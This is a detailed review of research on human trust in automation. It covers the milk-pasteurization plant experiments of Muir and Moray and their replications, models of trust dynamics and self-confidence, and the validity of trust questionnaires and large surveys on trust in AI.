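Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Jieun Lee later reprogrammed their plant to repeat the work, and she describes how it ran.

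Raw milk flowed into a main vat, and a pump moved it to a heater, where steam warmed it. A three-way valve then sorted the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C went to the output vat. Hotter milk had burned and went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the main vat for another pass. The operator had to pasteurize as much of the milk as possible, and the score was the share of the milk leaving the main vat that ended up properly pasteurized.

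In manual mode, the operator typed in a target flow rate for the pump. In automatic mode, a controller matched the pump's flow rate to the rate at which milk was entering the plant. Operators always set the flow and temperature of the steam by hand, so those who left the pump on automatic still had plenty to do.

The experimenters could give the pump two kinds of fault. With a control fault, the pump did not deliver the flow that the operator or the controller had set. With a display fault, the screen showed the wrong flow. Each fault could be absent, constant or variable, which made nine combinations. In Jieun Lee's version, a constant fault added 10%. If an operator set a pump with both constant faults to 20 litres per second, it delivered 22 and the screen showed 24.2. A variable control fault made the flow vary randomly around the target, with a standard deviation of 2%.

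After every run, the operators rated the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" to "extremely high". One question was about overall trust in the pump, and others covered its control, its display and the qualities in Muir's theory, such as competence, dependability and faith.

Jieun Lee ran the plant twice with new operators, in 2018 and afterwards. Her figures for the three studies are as follows:

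| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students | 6 female and 6 male engineering students |
| Runs with each version of the plant | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bonus | Yes | No | No |
| Average score | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 11.7% | 63.9% | 26.9% |

In the original experiment, six operators each completed four runs on each of nine plants, for a total of 216 runs. In the first replication, operators trained until they had kept their score above 80% for four runs in a row, which took between 8 and 17 sessions. They earned 2,460 yen for each session of about three hours. Three operators let the main vat run empty during the experiment, which shut the plant down, so Jieun Lee analysed the data from the other nine operators.

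### What raised and lowered trust

Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in an automated pump depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. In the terms of Muir's grid, technical competence mattered more than fiduciary responsibility.

Any sign of incompetence in a pump reduced operators' trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. For example, if a pump delivers the right flow but its display shows the wrong one, no milk burns unless the operator acts on the reading. In Muir and Moray's data, operators still trusted pumps with accurate displays most, pumps with constant display errors less, and pumps with variable display errors least. Trust followed the same order for control errors.

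Whether this was an overreaction depends on what the operator was trusting the pump to do. The plant was producing just as much milk, so an operator who only wanted milk had lost nothing. But an operator who might have to take over by hand needed to know the real flow, and a pump that misreports it is less trustworthy for that purpose. Jacovi and Miller would call these two contracts, and the pump had broken only the second. Expectations may also have played a part. Jieun Lee cites a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues for the idea that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they see that it isn't.

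In the first replication, the display had a smaller effect. Operators rated their overall trust at an average of 83 out of 100 for pumps with accurate displays and 75 for pumps with variable display errors. Control errors made no reliable difference, but this is weak evidence against the original finding because the variable control error was very small. At the default flow of 20 litres per second, its standard deviation was 0.4 litres per second, while the constant error was 2. Nine of the twelve operators said afterwards that they had noticed errors, but they could not tell control errors from display errors.

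Muir and Moray found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. One may be a pattern Jieun Lee describes in the original data, where trust tended to grow over the runs when the pump had no error or a constant one, but not when the error varied. A reasonable explanation is that operators can learn to allow for a constant error. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, they can ask for 18.2 litres per second to get 20. They can't correct a random error this way, so more practice does not make the pump more useful.

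### How far distrust spread

When operators lost trust in one function of the pump, they also trusted its other function less. For example, an operator who saw a false display on the pump might also trust its control less. But their distrust did not extend to an independent component of the same plant, or to other plants. That component was probably the three-way valve, since Jieun Lee dropped the questions about the valve on the grounds that the pump's faults had not affected the original answers.

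The operators judged the pump and the valve separately, but within the pump they did not distinguish between the control and the display, which could fail independently. Lee and See would describe this as functional specificity that stops at the level of the component.

The second replication supports the idea that distrust spreads within a component. Its operators, all engineering students, trusted both the pump's control and its display less when the display had a variable error. In the first replication, however, display errors lowered overall trust but had no reliable effect on trust in the control or the display.

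The original result is mostly good news for designers, because a faulty sensor on one machine need not ruin an operator's trust in the whole control room. However, the milk plant's components were easy to tell apart, and the effect on trust is harder to predict when operators cannot distinguish them.

### Did faith come first?

Muir and Moray found that faith best predicted operators' overall trust at first, then dependability and then predictability. They took the operators' ratings at three points, from the first training session to the end of the experiment, and used regression to find the best predictor at each. Many later researchers built on this finding.

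*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reported Jieun Lee's first replication, in which dependability was the best predictor throughout. In her second replication, dependability was again the best predictor at every point except the end of training, when faith was. The entry for *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* in FORRT's atlas of replications records the 2021 attempt as failed. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported further experiments with the reprogrammed plant.

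None of these studies is strong enough to settle the order. If the original analysis used one set of ratings from each of six operators, a regression with three predictors and a constant had only two degrees of freedom left, so a single unusual operator could change the order. The replication had nine operators, and at two of the points their ratings of predictability and dependability were too similar for the regression to separate them properly. The safest conclusion is that people's first judgements of a machine can rest on several things, as Lee and See also concluded from theory.

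The two studies also had different results for competence and responsibility. In the first replication, responsibility was the better predictor of trust in eight of the nine versions of the plant. But the two questions were close in meaning. The competence question was whether the pump performed its function properly, and the responsibility question was whether it performed the task it was designed to do in the system. Correlations between the two ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, so operators probably saw little difference between them.

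### Use and monitoring

Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also watched it less the more they trusted it. In his 1992 University of Illinois dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee likewise found that operators checked untrusted automation more often.

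Sheridan and Hennessy had predicted both effects in 1984. The finding on monitoring also helps to explain misuse. If operators look less often at a controller they trust, they will take longer to notice when it becomes unreliable, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did.

Jieun Lee found a weaker link between trust and use. Across the 324 runs of her first replication, the correlation between overall trust and time on automatic was 0.31. Across the 90 runs of the second it was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. This was partly because many operators hardly ever changed modes. Of the nine in the first analysis, three always controlled the pump by hand and three always left it on automatic. For those six, trust could go up or down from run to run without any effect on use. A correlation pooled over all the runs therefore reflects differences between people more than what one person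 does when trust changes.

Jieun Lee suggests that people in 2018 used automatic mode so much more than people in the 1980s because automation had become familiar. But the operators in her second replication, who came from the same period and country, used automatic mode only 27% of the time, which counts against this explanation. The difference between the first replication and the original is also less impressive than its effect size implies (a Cohen's d of almost 24, when 0.8 conventionally counts as large). The degrees of freedom suggest that she compared averages for the nine versions of the plant rather than for the operators, which hides the very large differences between operators. Three people always used automatic mode and three never did, so one or two different recruits could have changed the average substantially.

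It is also unclear whether lower trust caused operators to switch to manual control. The experimenters changed the pump, and then both trust and use changed. The faults may have lowered trust, which then made operators switch. Or operators may have switched simply because manual control was now producing more milk, and lowered their ratings for the same reason. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change people's trust without changing the pump.

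### How trust changed from trial to trial

John Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust moves over time. They used regression to identify what caused it to change, and then fitted a time-series model that they called a trust transfer function. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the US Air Force that Lee and Moray reviewed, give the fitted equation as

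$$T_t=0.570\,T_{t-1}-0.740\,F_t+0.740(0.400)\,F_{t-1}+0.062\,P_t-0.062(0.210)\,P_{t-1}$$

Here $T_t$ is trust on the current trial, on a scale from 1 to 10, and $T_{t-1}$ is trust on the previous trial. $P$ is performance, the combined output of the operator and the automation as a percentage of the best possible. $F$ is a code for the size of the fault, where 0 means no fault and 1, 2, 3 and 4 mean average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, respectively.

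The first term carries over 57% of the trust from the previous trial. The terms in $P_t$ and $F_t$ are the immediate effects. Ten extra points of performance raise trust by 0.62, and each step in the fault code lowers it by 0.74. The last performance term slightly reduces the carry-over from a good previous trial.

The term in $F_{t-1}$ looks odd at first, because it is positive, as if an earlier fault made people more trusting. It's easier to understand after rearranging the two fault terms:

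$$-0.740F_t+0.296F_{t-1}=-0.444F_t-0.296(F_t-F_{t-1})$$

Trust depends on how large a fault is and how much it has grown since the last trial. A new fault therefore reduces trust more than an equally large one that was already there.

Suppose performance is steady at 80% and trust has settled at 9.1. A fault with code 3 begins on trial 2 and ends after trial 4. The table compares a harmless fault, which leaves performance at 80%, with a harmful one, which reduces it to 60% for as long as the fault lasts. (The coefficients are the published ones, while the fault and the performance figures are invented.)

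| Trial | Fault code | Trust, harmless fault | Trust, harmful fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 8.9 | 8.6 |

For trial 2 with the harmless fault, the calculation is 0.570 × 9.11 for the old trust, minus 0.740 × 3 for the fault, plus 0.062 × 80 for current performance, minus 0.013 × 80 for earlier performance. This comes to 6.9.

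The harmless fault lowers trust by more than two points, although the plant produces as much as before. In the equation, even a fault with code 1 lowers trust as much as a 12-point fall in performance does. This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that incompetence lowers trust even when it does no harm.

Trust changes quickly at first and then slowly. If the harmless fault went on indefinitely, trust would eventually fall by 3.1 points, with 72% of that drop on the first trial. After that, the remaining gap closes by 43% per trial. The first-order equation in the previous section has no large initial drop, so it only approximates what Lee and Moray found. In his dissertation, John Lee also reported that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

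According to Jieun Lee, Lee and Moray found that trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and could then recover while the fault continued. In the table, trust keeps falling because the assumed performance stays at 60%. But operators may learn to work around a fault. If performance returned to 80% on trial 3 with the fault still present, trust would rise from 5.7 to 6.1.

The model uses only recent values of faults and performance. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding values from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. Older events still affect current trust, but only through their effect on earlier trust.

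The equation also has no constant term, so with no faults trust settles at about 0.114 times performance. That gives 10, the top of the scale, at 88% performance, and 11, which is above the scale, at 97%. Lee and Moray may have measured each quantity relative to its average, or the constant may have been lost when others copied the equation. Adding a constant would shift every figure in a column of the table by the same amount, so it would change the levels but not the falls and recoveries.

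Another weakness is that the fault codes only rank the faults by size, but the equation uses them as measurements. The steps from 15% to 20% and from 20% to 30% both count as 1, although the second is twice as big. Moray also explained that the pump's actual error varied randomly around each average, so operators never saw a steady 15% or 30%.

### Trust and self-confidence

Trust alone cannot predict whether someone will use a machine, because the choice also depends on how well they think they can do the job manually. An operator who only partly trusts the automatic controller but runs the pump badly by hand will probably leave it on automatic. John Lee's dissertation and his 1994 article with Moray therefore compared operators' trust in the automation with their self-confidence, meaning their belief in their ability to do the job manually.

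The prediction depends on the difference between the two ratings. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the controller 7 out of 10, but one rates her confidence in her own manual control 5 and the other rates his 8. She should choose automatic control and he should choose manual. A fault that makes manual control harder could also lead him to choose automatic control by lowering his self-confidence, without increasing his trust in the controller.

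Two other things affect the choice. One is inertia, since people tend to keep the mode they are already using. The other is a personal bias towards automatic or manual control. A simplified equation with invented coefficients illustrates how these combine:

$$U_t=0.7\,U_{t-1}+5(T_t-S_t)+b$$

$U$ is the percentage of the trial spent on automatic, $T$ is trust, $S$ is self-confidence and $b$ is the operator's bias. An operator with a bias of 15 whose trust exceeds her self-confidence by 2 settles at 83% use. A fault then lowers her trust until it is 1 below her self-confidence. She spends 68% of the next trial on automatic, then 58%, then 50%, and eventually settles at 33%. Another operator with the same ratings after the fault but a bias of 25 would settle at 67%. An observer who looked at only one trial or one operator could easily misjudge how much trust mattered.

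In his second experiment, John Lee tested a model of this general kind on a plant with three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the controllers. In the third experiment, the model still described operators' behaviour under different faults, and the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation, which Hoff and Bashir would call dispositional trust.

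Those percentages are high for a study of human behaviour, but they do not measure the effect of trust alone. If most operators usually keep the same mode, a model that includes their habits will predict well even if trust adds little. A better test would be how well the model predicts the trials on which operators switch.

Jieun Lee's second replication offers a rough check on the difference between trust and self-confidence. She sorted the 90 runs by which rating was higher:

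| | Runs | Time on automatic | Manual pump adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust higher | 33 | 31% | 19 |
| Self-confidence higher | 49 | 25% | 45 |
| Equal | 8 | 18% | 22 |

The first two rows differ in the expected direction, most clearly in the number of manual adjustments. But the difference in time on automatic is small, and the runs with equal ratings should fall between the other two groups but do not. Both ratings were above 90 in those eight runs, so perhaps operators who felt that either mode would work preferred to do the job themselves. The two ratings were also correlated (0.59), which leaves less of a difference between them for the model to use. Ten operators produced all these runs, so a few people's habits could account for much of the pattern.

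A difference between two ratings also leaves out people's concern about how trustworthy they seem to others, which influenced some operators in the study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000).

### The advantage of known faults

In these experiments, the researchers set the machine's capability in software. If operators lowered their ratings when the pump began to deliver 10% too much milk, the researchers knew what had changed, when and by how much. For the same runs, they had a system-side measure (the size of the error) and human-side measures (the ratings and the use of automatic mode). Getting both is much harder with a real machine, because researchers don't choose its faults.

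This design comes close to Jacovi and Miller's causal test. Muir and Moray's operators passed it in the sense that they trusted better pumps more. The experiments could also measure resolution, because each operator rated nine versions of the plant that differed in known ways.

The researchers were less able to establish whether operators trusted the pumps the right amount. There is no clear way to tell whether a mark of 75 on a 100-millimetre line is the right rating for a pump that reads 10% too high. An operator who rated every pump 20 points higher than another operator did might be overtrusting, or might just use the line differently. To measure trust calibration, the researchers would have had to ask for something they could check, such as the flow the operator expected from the pump.

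It is also unclear how much of the operators' reliance was appropriate. The six students in the original study left the pump on manual 88% of the time. This may not have been disuse, because they scored 97.3% and automatic mode could have improved their output only slightly. Whether an operator should use a controller depends on how well the controller works and how well the operator does without it. The experimenter could have measured this by assigning the modes and having each operator run each version once in each mode.

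These experiments suggest that automation researchers cared about more than reliability, contrary to the familiar story. They varied reliability to find out whether trust would change with it, and Muir and Moray hoped to use the results to improve how people and machines divide the work. The idea of appropriate reliance was therefore part of laboratory research by the 1990s, although the main results were about whether trust and use were correlated.

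### From the milk plant to the cockpit

The samples were small, and most of the operators whose backgrounds are known were engineering students. Repeated runs give a good picture of each person, but 216 runs by six people are evidence about only those six. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that large individual differences, and interactions between trust, workload and risk, make it hard to predict who will use automation.

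The stakes were also low, since a mistake wasted simulated milk and at worst cost an operator part of a bonus. Riley's experiments in 1994 suggested that people rely less on automation when its errors could have serious consequences and it has already proved unreliable. In a 2018 study of professional rail operators, Balfe and colleagues found that predictability was an important part of trust. Jieun Lee, who cites the study, thinks that people responsible for real trains may be unable to ignore minor errors that students can dismiss.

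In work for the Air Force, Raeth and Reising applied the milk plant results to aircraft. They wanted an aircraft's computer to predict how much work a pilot would be willing to hand over, and started from Lee and Moray's equation. The equation covered faults only up to 35%, so they added a code 5 for complete failure, which put everything between 35% and 100% into one step. John Lee advised them to set code 5 at 45%, as a more likely extension of his data. They kept it at 100% so that the model could handle a total breakdown, and acknowledged that no experiment supported this.

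They also added danger, which limited how far trust could recover, and a longer memory. In the model, experienced pilots weighed a long stretch of the automation's past behavior, while inexperienced ones reacted mostly to what it was doing at present. Moray had found no use for a longer memory, but his operators were novices in a harmless setting, so it was reasonable to try one for pilots.

The change in time step was less visible. The original coefficients describe changes from one trial in the plant to the next. Raeth and Reising applied them to observations twelve seconds apart, although Riley had pointed out to them that the plant ran much more slowly than a military flight. An operator who regains 43% of her lost trust per trial would not necessarily regain 43% every twelve seconds.

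They then ran the model, with no real pilots taking part, through a simulated three-hour attack mission in which a decision aid failed twice, for five minutes each time. The experienced simulated pilot's trust fell to 46% of its maximum in the first failure and 45% in the second, and the inexperienced one's fell to 45% and 42%. These small differences came from the memories that the two modellers had given the simulated pilots.

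## Questionnaires and opinion surveys

Muir and Moray's operators rated their overall trust in the pump by marking a line, which took only a few seconds. A researcher can repeat such a rating dozens of times and follow trust as it rises and falls. But two operators can make the same mark for different reasons, one because the display is wrong and the other because he dislikes machines. Carelessness also affects a single rating more, because careless answers tend to cancel out over several questions.

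Single ratings are still common. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) covers 173 experiments, published up to June 2021, in which people reported their trust in a machine or computer system. About an eighth used one question, and another eighth used two, most often John Lee and Moray's pair about trust and self-confidence. In a third of the experiments, researchers wrote their own questionnaire. The most popular ready-made questionnaire, a 12-item scale by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, appeared in 21.7%.

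### A scale made from words

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) described the work on this scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, before the journal article came out in 2000. They objected that earlier questionnaires reflected each researcher's own theory, and wanted to start from what people mean by "trust". They also wanted to check two common assumptions: that distrust is simply the opposite of trust, and that trust in a machine resembles trust in a person.

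Jian and colleagues began with 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauruses. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics described trust and distrust in writing, which supplied 38 more words. The students also sorted the original 138 into words with a positive, negative or no relation to trust. The researchers then removed 60 words that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous. (They reported that 96 were left, but 138 plus 38 minus 60 is 116.) They kept any word that came from an earlier questionnaire, even if the students thought it had nothing to do with trust, which is why "familiarity" stayed on the list.

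Next, 120 other students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some were thinking of people, some of automated systems and some of nothing in particular. For automated systems, the five words closest to trust were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity". Jian and colleagues used the 15 words most positively related to trust and the 15 most negatively related in the last study.

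Jian and colleagues had 30 people judge the similarity of every pair of words, 435 pairs in all. The sample screen in the report shows the pair "love" and "sneaky" under the heading of trust between people and automated systems. A clustering program then built a tree by joining the most similar words first and then joining the resulting groups. Cutting this tree near its root gives two large groups, one for trust and one for distrust, while cutting it further out gives many small groups. Jian and colleagues chose a cut that would give roughly as many groups as an earlier factor analysis had, 11 to 13, and wrote 12 statements from the result. For example, the group "cruel" and "harm" corresponds to a statement that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome.

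The reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales for human-robot interaction (2025) note that Jian and colleagues tested words but did not report how they turned them into the statements that make up the finished scale. No participant in the three studies rated an actual machine. This makes it less surprising that participants ordered trust words for machines much as they did for people (the rank correlation was 0.89), since without a machine to think about, they may have relied on what the words mean between people.

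### How distrust became low trust

Jian and colleagues compared each word's average rating for trust with its average rating for distrust. For automated systems, the correlation was −0.95. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, and that anything else could explain at most about 10% of the variance, because 1 − 0.95² is about 0.10.

Many researchers therefore reverse the five negative statements and average all 12. If T is a person's average on the seven positive statements and D the average on the five negative ones, both on a scale from 1 to 7, the single score is

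$$S=\frac{7T+5(8-D)}{12}$$

But the correlation was across words, and the trust and distrust ratings came from different people. It shows that the more closely a word such as "betray" is related to distrust, the less closely it is related to trust. "Joy" and "sorrow" are also opposite in meaning, yet a father at his daughter's wedding may feel both. To find out whether a user can trust and distrust a machine at once, researchers need to have the same person rate both their trust and their distrust of the same machine.

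With this formula, people with very different attitudes can get the same score. For example, a newcomer to a chatbot who has hardly any opinion of it might average 2 on the trust statements and 1.2 on the distrust statements, which gives a score of 4. An experienced user who trusts it to write poems but is very suspicious of its references might average 6 and 6.8, which also gives a score of 4.

Madsen and Gregor published a rival scale in 2000, for computer programs that help people make decisions. It has 25 statements in five groups: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Each group gets its own score, so a researcher can see when someone understands a program but has no faith in it. Madsen and Gregor defined trust as confidence in a program's advice and willingness to act on it, which differs from Lee and See's definition. Only 4.0% of the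 experiments that Razin and Feigh collected used this scale. Jian's scale is probably used more partly because it is more convenient, with fewer than half as many statements.

### Statements that would not suit a pump

In 2023, Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed the Trust Scale for the AI Context, a questionnaire for explainable AI. Its eight statements are partly based on Jian's. Respondents say, for instance, whether they find the AI's outputs very predictable and whether they are wary of it. An operator in the milk plant could have answered the same questions about the plant's automation.

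Other recent scales go further beyond a machine's performance. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) used the revised Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has nine statements about competence, benevolence, perceived risk and "structural assurance". Benevolence here means that the technology acts in the user's interest even without obligation or reward. Structural assurance is the belief that reliable legal, contractual or physical safeguards support its use. Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, developed for robots, covers ethics and sincerity as well as reliability and capability. Respondents can answer "does not fit" if a quality such as sincerity doesn't seem to apply to the robot.

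| Quality rated | Scale | Applied to a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable outputs | Trust Scale for the AI Context | Makes sense |
| A sense of loss if it became unavailable | Madsen and Gregor | Possible, if odd |
| Legal and contractual safeguards | Human-Computer Trust Scale | Applies to the plant's owner or the manufacturer |
| Benevolence | Human-Computer Trust Scale | Makes no sense |
| Sincerity | Ullman and Malle | Makes no sense |
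| Underhanded behaviour | Jian and colleagues | Makes no sense |

The last row shows that trust questionnaires used moral language before the shift to trust in AI. Respondents to the most popular scale of the automation era had to say whether a system was deceptive and underhanded, and whether it had integrity. At best, an operator might have called a pump "deceptive" because its display was wrong. These statements suit a chatbot better than industrial equipment, but this is an accident of method, because Jian and colleagues drew on dictionaries and on research about romantic partners.

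The party whose behaviour respondents judge has changed. When people rate the benevolence of a face recognition system that the police use, their answers probably reflect their opinion of the police.

There are now many trust questionnaires, and they overlap. *Measuring Trust* compared the wording of 46 of them, with 626 items in total, from research on trust in automation, people and e-commerce.

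### One factor or two

In 2008, Randall Spain and colleagues tested Jian's scale on automation and found that the trust and distrust statements formed two separate factors. A factor is an unobserved quality that would explain why people's answers to certain statements rise and fall together. A statement's loading shows how closely the answers to it follow that quality.

Scharowski and colleagues repeated the test for AI with 1,485 people in the United States. An early version of their paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, also covers Hoffman's scale. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and rated the AI after each. One system worked properly and the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The failing car apparently did not slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

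The early version reports how well different models reproduce the correlations between answers. The first two values in the table measure error, so lower is better, and the last should be close to 1. The conventional limits are in brackets.

| Model | RMSEA (below 0.06) | SRMR (up to 0.08) | CFI (0.95 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian's scale, one factor, 12 statements | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
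| Jian's scale, two factors, 10 statements | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.961 |
| Hoffman's scale, one factor, 8 statements | 0.073 | 0.021 | 0.986 |

The single-factor model fits badly on every measure. The two-factor model fits better, but its RMSEA is still almost twice the limit. The comparison also favours it, because Scharowski and colleagues had first removed two problematic statements. "I am wary of the AI" loaded almost equally on both factors. The two factors together explained only a quarter of the variance in answers to "I am familiar with the AI", which is reasonable, since someone can be very familiar with a bad chatbot. Both statements evidently go back to words that stood alone in Jian's cluster analysis, "beware" and "familiarity".

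In the later version of the paper, Scharowski and colleagues keep all 12 statements but still recommend two separate scores, one for the first five statements and one for the other seven. They advise against combining them. Trust and distrust correlated at about −0.70 across their participants' answers, a good deal weaker than the −0.95 that Jian found across words. These are the average scores:

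| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, no failure | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, fails to slow down | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Both scores changed in the right direction, so the scale can distinguish a good system from a terrible one, but that is an easy test. It doesn't show whether the scale could distinguish a chatbot that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80%. The participants also watched a pedestrian in apparent danger but had nothing at stake themselves, so by Jacovi and Miller's standard they were not vulnerable to the car.

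### Distrust, or just negative wording?

The five distrust statements are also the only negatively worded ones. People sometimes misread negative statements or agree with statements regardless of content, and either can produce a second factor that has nothing to do with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on theory to justify separating trust from distrust. Razin and Feigh advise caution about any factor that merely separates positive statements from negative ones.

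A third possibility is that the factors separate competence from morals, because the distrust statements mostly concern deceit and harm while the trust statements mostly concern reliability. The answers to "The AI has integrity" are evidence against this, because the statement is moral but positive, and it loaded at 0.84 on the same factor as reliability. That result could reflect either a real difference between trust and distrust or an effect of wording, and the data don't show which. A better test would add statements such as "The AI is unreliable", which are negative but concern only competence. If they loaded on the distrust factor, wording would be the more likely explanation.

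This also affects how to interpret the good fit of Hoffman's scale. Only one of its eight statements is negative, so the scale was unlikely to split into two factors, whether or not distrust is separate from trust.

Even so, the advice to report two scores seems right. It takes no extra effort, and anyone who prefers a single score can calculate it from the two.

### Order, length and short forms

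A questionnaire can also push answers in one direction. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested Jian's scale for this in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* and found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. The order may be one cause, because the five negative statements come before the seven positive ones. Shuffling the statements for each respondent stops a fixed order from favouring particular answers, but it does not correct any bias caused by the wording.

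The skew matters little when comparing two systems with the same version of the scale, but more when someone concludes from an average of 5 out of 7 that people trust a product.

Researchers most often support the quality of a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its statements. For k statements with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, its standardized form is

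$$\alpha=\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

If the average correlation between statements is 0.3, a scale of three statements has an alpha of 0.56 and a scale of 12 has an alpha of 0.84, because it has more statements. A high alpha also doesn't show what the statements measure, since 12 questions about how much someone likes chocolate would have one too.

Scharowski and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.96 for six trust statements from Jian's scale and considered this a strength. Razin and Feigh, however, treat values above 0.95, or even 0.9, as a sign of redundancy. For six statements, an alpha of 0.96 implies an average correlation between statements of about 0.80, far above the 0.15 to 0.50 that Razin and Feigh recommend. The correlation is this high partly because Scharowski and colleagues pooled the answers about good and bad systems. A chatbot that calls the sky brown gets lower ratings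 on every statement, so the statements correlate more strongly than they would among users of one ordinary chatbot.

This redundancy makes short forms possible. Three statements with an average correlation of 0.80 would still have an alpha of 0.92. In 2025 psychologists validated a three-item form of Jian's scale, and it predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI system about as well as the full scale did. A form this short can track trust from one task to the next, as Muir and Moray's single rating did, and its extra statements give some protection against careless answers. But it can't separate trust from distrust if all its statements are positive.

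### Sixty-two instruments

Razin and Feigh found 62 different questionnaires for trust in machines. For 24% of them, nobody had reported any test of reliability or validity, and for another 24% the only evidence was Cronbach's alpha. Of the questionnaires that divide trust into several factors, 54% had at least some evidence of both reliability and validity, compared with 17% of those that treat trust as one thing.

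They then compared the better-tested questionnaires, matched factors that had different names, and arrived at a list of ten factors. They believe a consensus is emerging on what trust in machines consists of.

This matching helps readers compare questionnaires, since one researcher's "competence" may be another's "performance". It is weaker evidence that trust has this structure. Questionnaire writers often borrow items and whole factors from one another, so two questionnaires can agree because they share a source. Razin and Feigh also did the matching themselves, and different judges might have grouped the factors differently. Some of the original evidence is also weak. Marcel Heerink and colleagues, whose questionnaire is on the list, used data from only 30 people to support 19 relationships among eight factors. With a sample that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 to be statistically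 significant at the usual 5% level.

### From one pump to "AI"

Many people who now answer questions about trust in AI have never used the system they are asked about, or have no particular system in mind, whereas operators in the milk plant rated a pump they had just used.

The surveys by Beltrão and colleagues fall between the two. In one set, 711 people, most of them in Asia, watched a short video about police use of face recognition in China and London. In another, 227 people watched a news segment about paying by face. Both groups then completed the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which the researchers describe as a measure of propensity to trust a technology. Participants also chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it".

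The two methods agreed only loosely, so a person's plain statement of trust is a poor guide to their score on the nine statements. Beltrão and colleagues had to merge the seven descriptions into four before the average scores differed reliably between all the groups. Their F statistics imply that these four groups accounted for about 17% of the variance in scale scores in the first study and 16% in the second. The agreement may be loose because the scale includes risk and legal protection, and people can reasonably trust a technology they consider risky.

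To help researchers interpret the scores, Beltrão and colleagues suggest that moderate to high trust is generally healthy and that complete trust may be a sign of overtrust. This is better than treating the highest score as the best, but it still interprets scores without any information about the system. Even moderate trust in the police system is too much if the system often picks out the wrong person.

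*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the largest recent survey, covered trust in AI systems broadly rather than in an individual machine. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% used AI regularly. The share willing to trust AI was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. Trust had declined in the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

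At least a fifth of the respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, like Zuboff's bank analyst.

But a figure of 46% cannot show whether the public trusts AI too much or too little, because it would be the same whether people trusted good systems or poor ones. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, half have a good system in mind and half a poor one. If the 46 who trust AI are all thinking of good systems, 96 respondents are right and only the four who distrust a good system are wrong. If all 46 are thinking of poor systems, only the four who distrust a poor system are right.

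The comparisons between countries and years have the same weakness. People in emerging economies may trust AI too readily, or they may have found more uses for which it works well. The decline since 2022 might mean that bad publicity frightened people away from useful tools, or that users had seen enough false answers to form a more accurate opinion. A survey could help distinguish between these explanations by naming a product and a task and asking people how often they expect the product to be right. Researchers could then compare those expectations with the results of tests of the product.

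For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether people's attitudes are well founded. A government that wants to know whether citizens will accept AI in hospitals needs to know what their attitudes are, and a large, carefully sampled survey is the best way to find out.

### From the rating to the act

If trust is an attitude, asking people about it is the most direct way to measure it. But the attitude predicts behaviour imperfectly. In Jieun Lee's replications of the milk plant experiment, the two were only weakly correlated.

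Better questionnaires would close only a little of this gap. Measurement error weakens a correlation in a predictable way. If the behaviour itself is measured perfectly, and the questionnaire has reliability ρ, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.50. A crude rating with a reliability of 0.64 would show a correlation of 0.40, and an excellent scale with a reliability of 0.96 would show 0.49. Even a perfect scale would show only 0.50, because reliance also depends on factors that Lee and See placed between attitude and action, such as workload and self-confidence.

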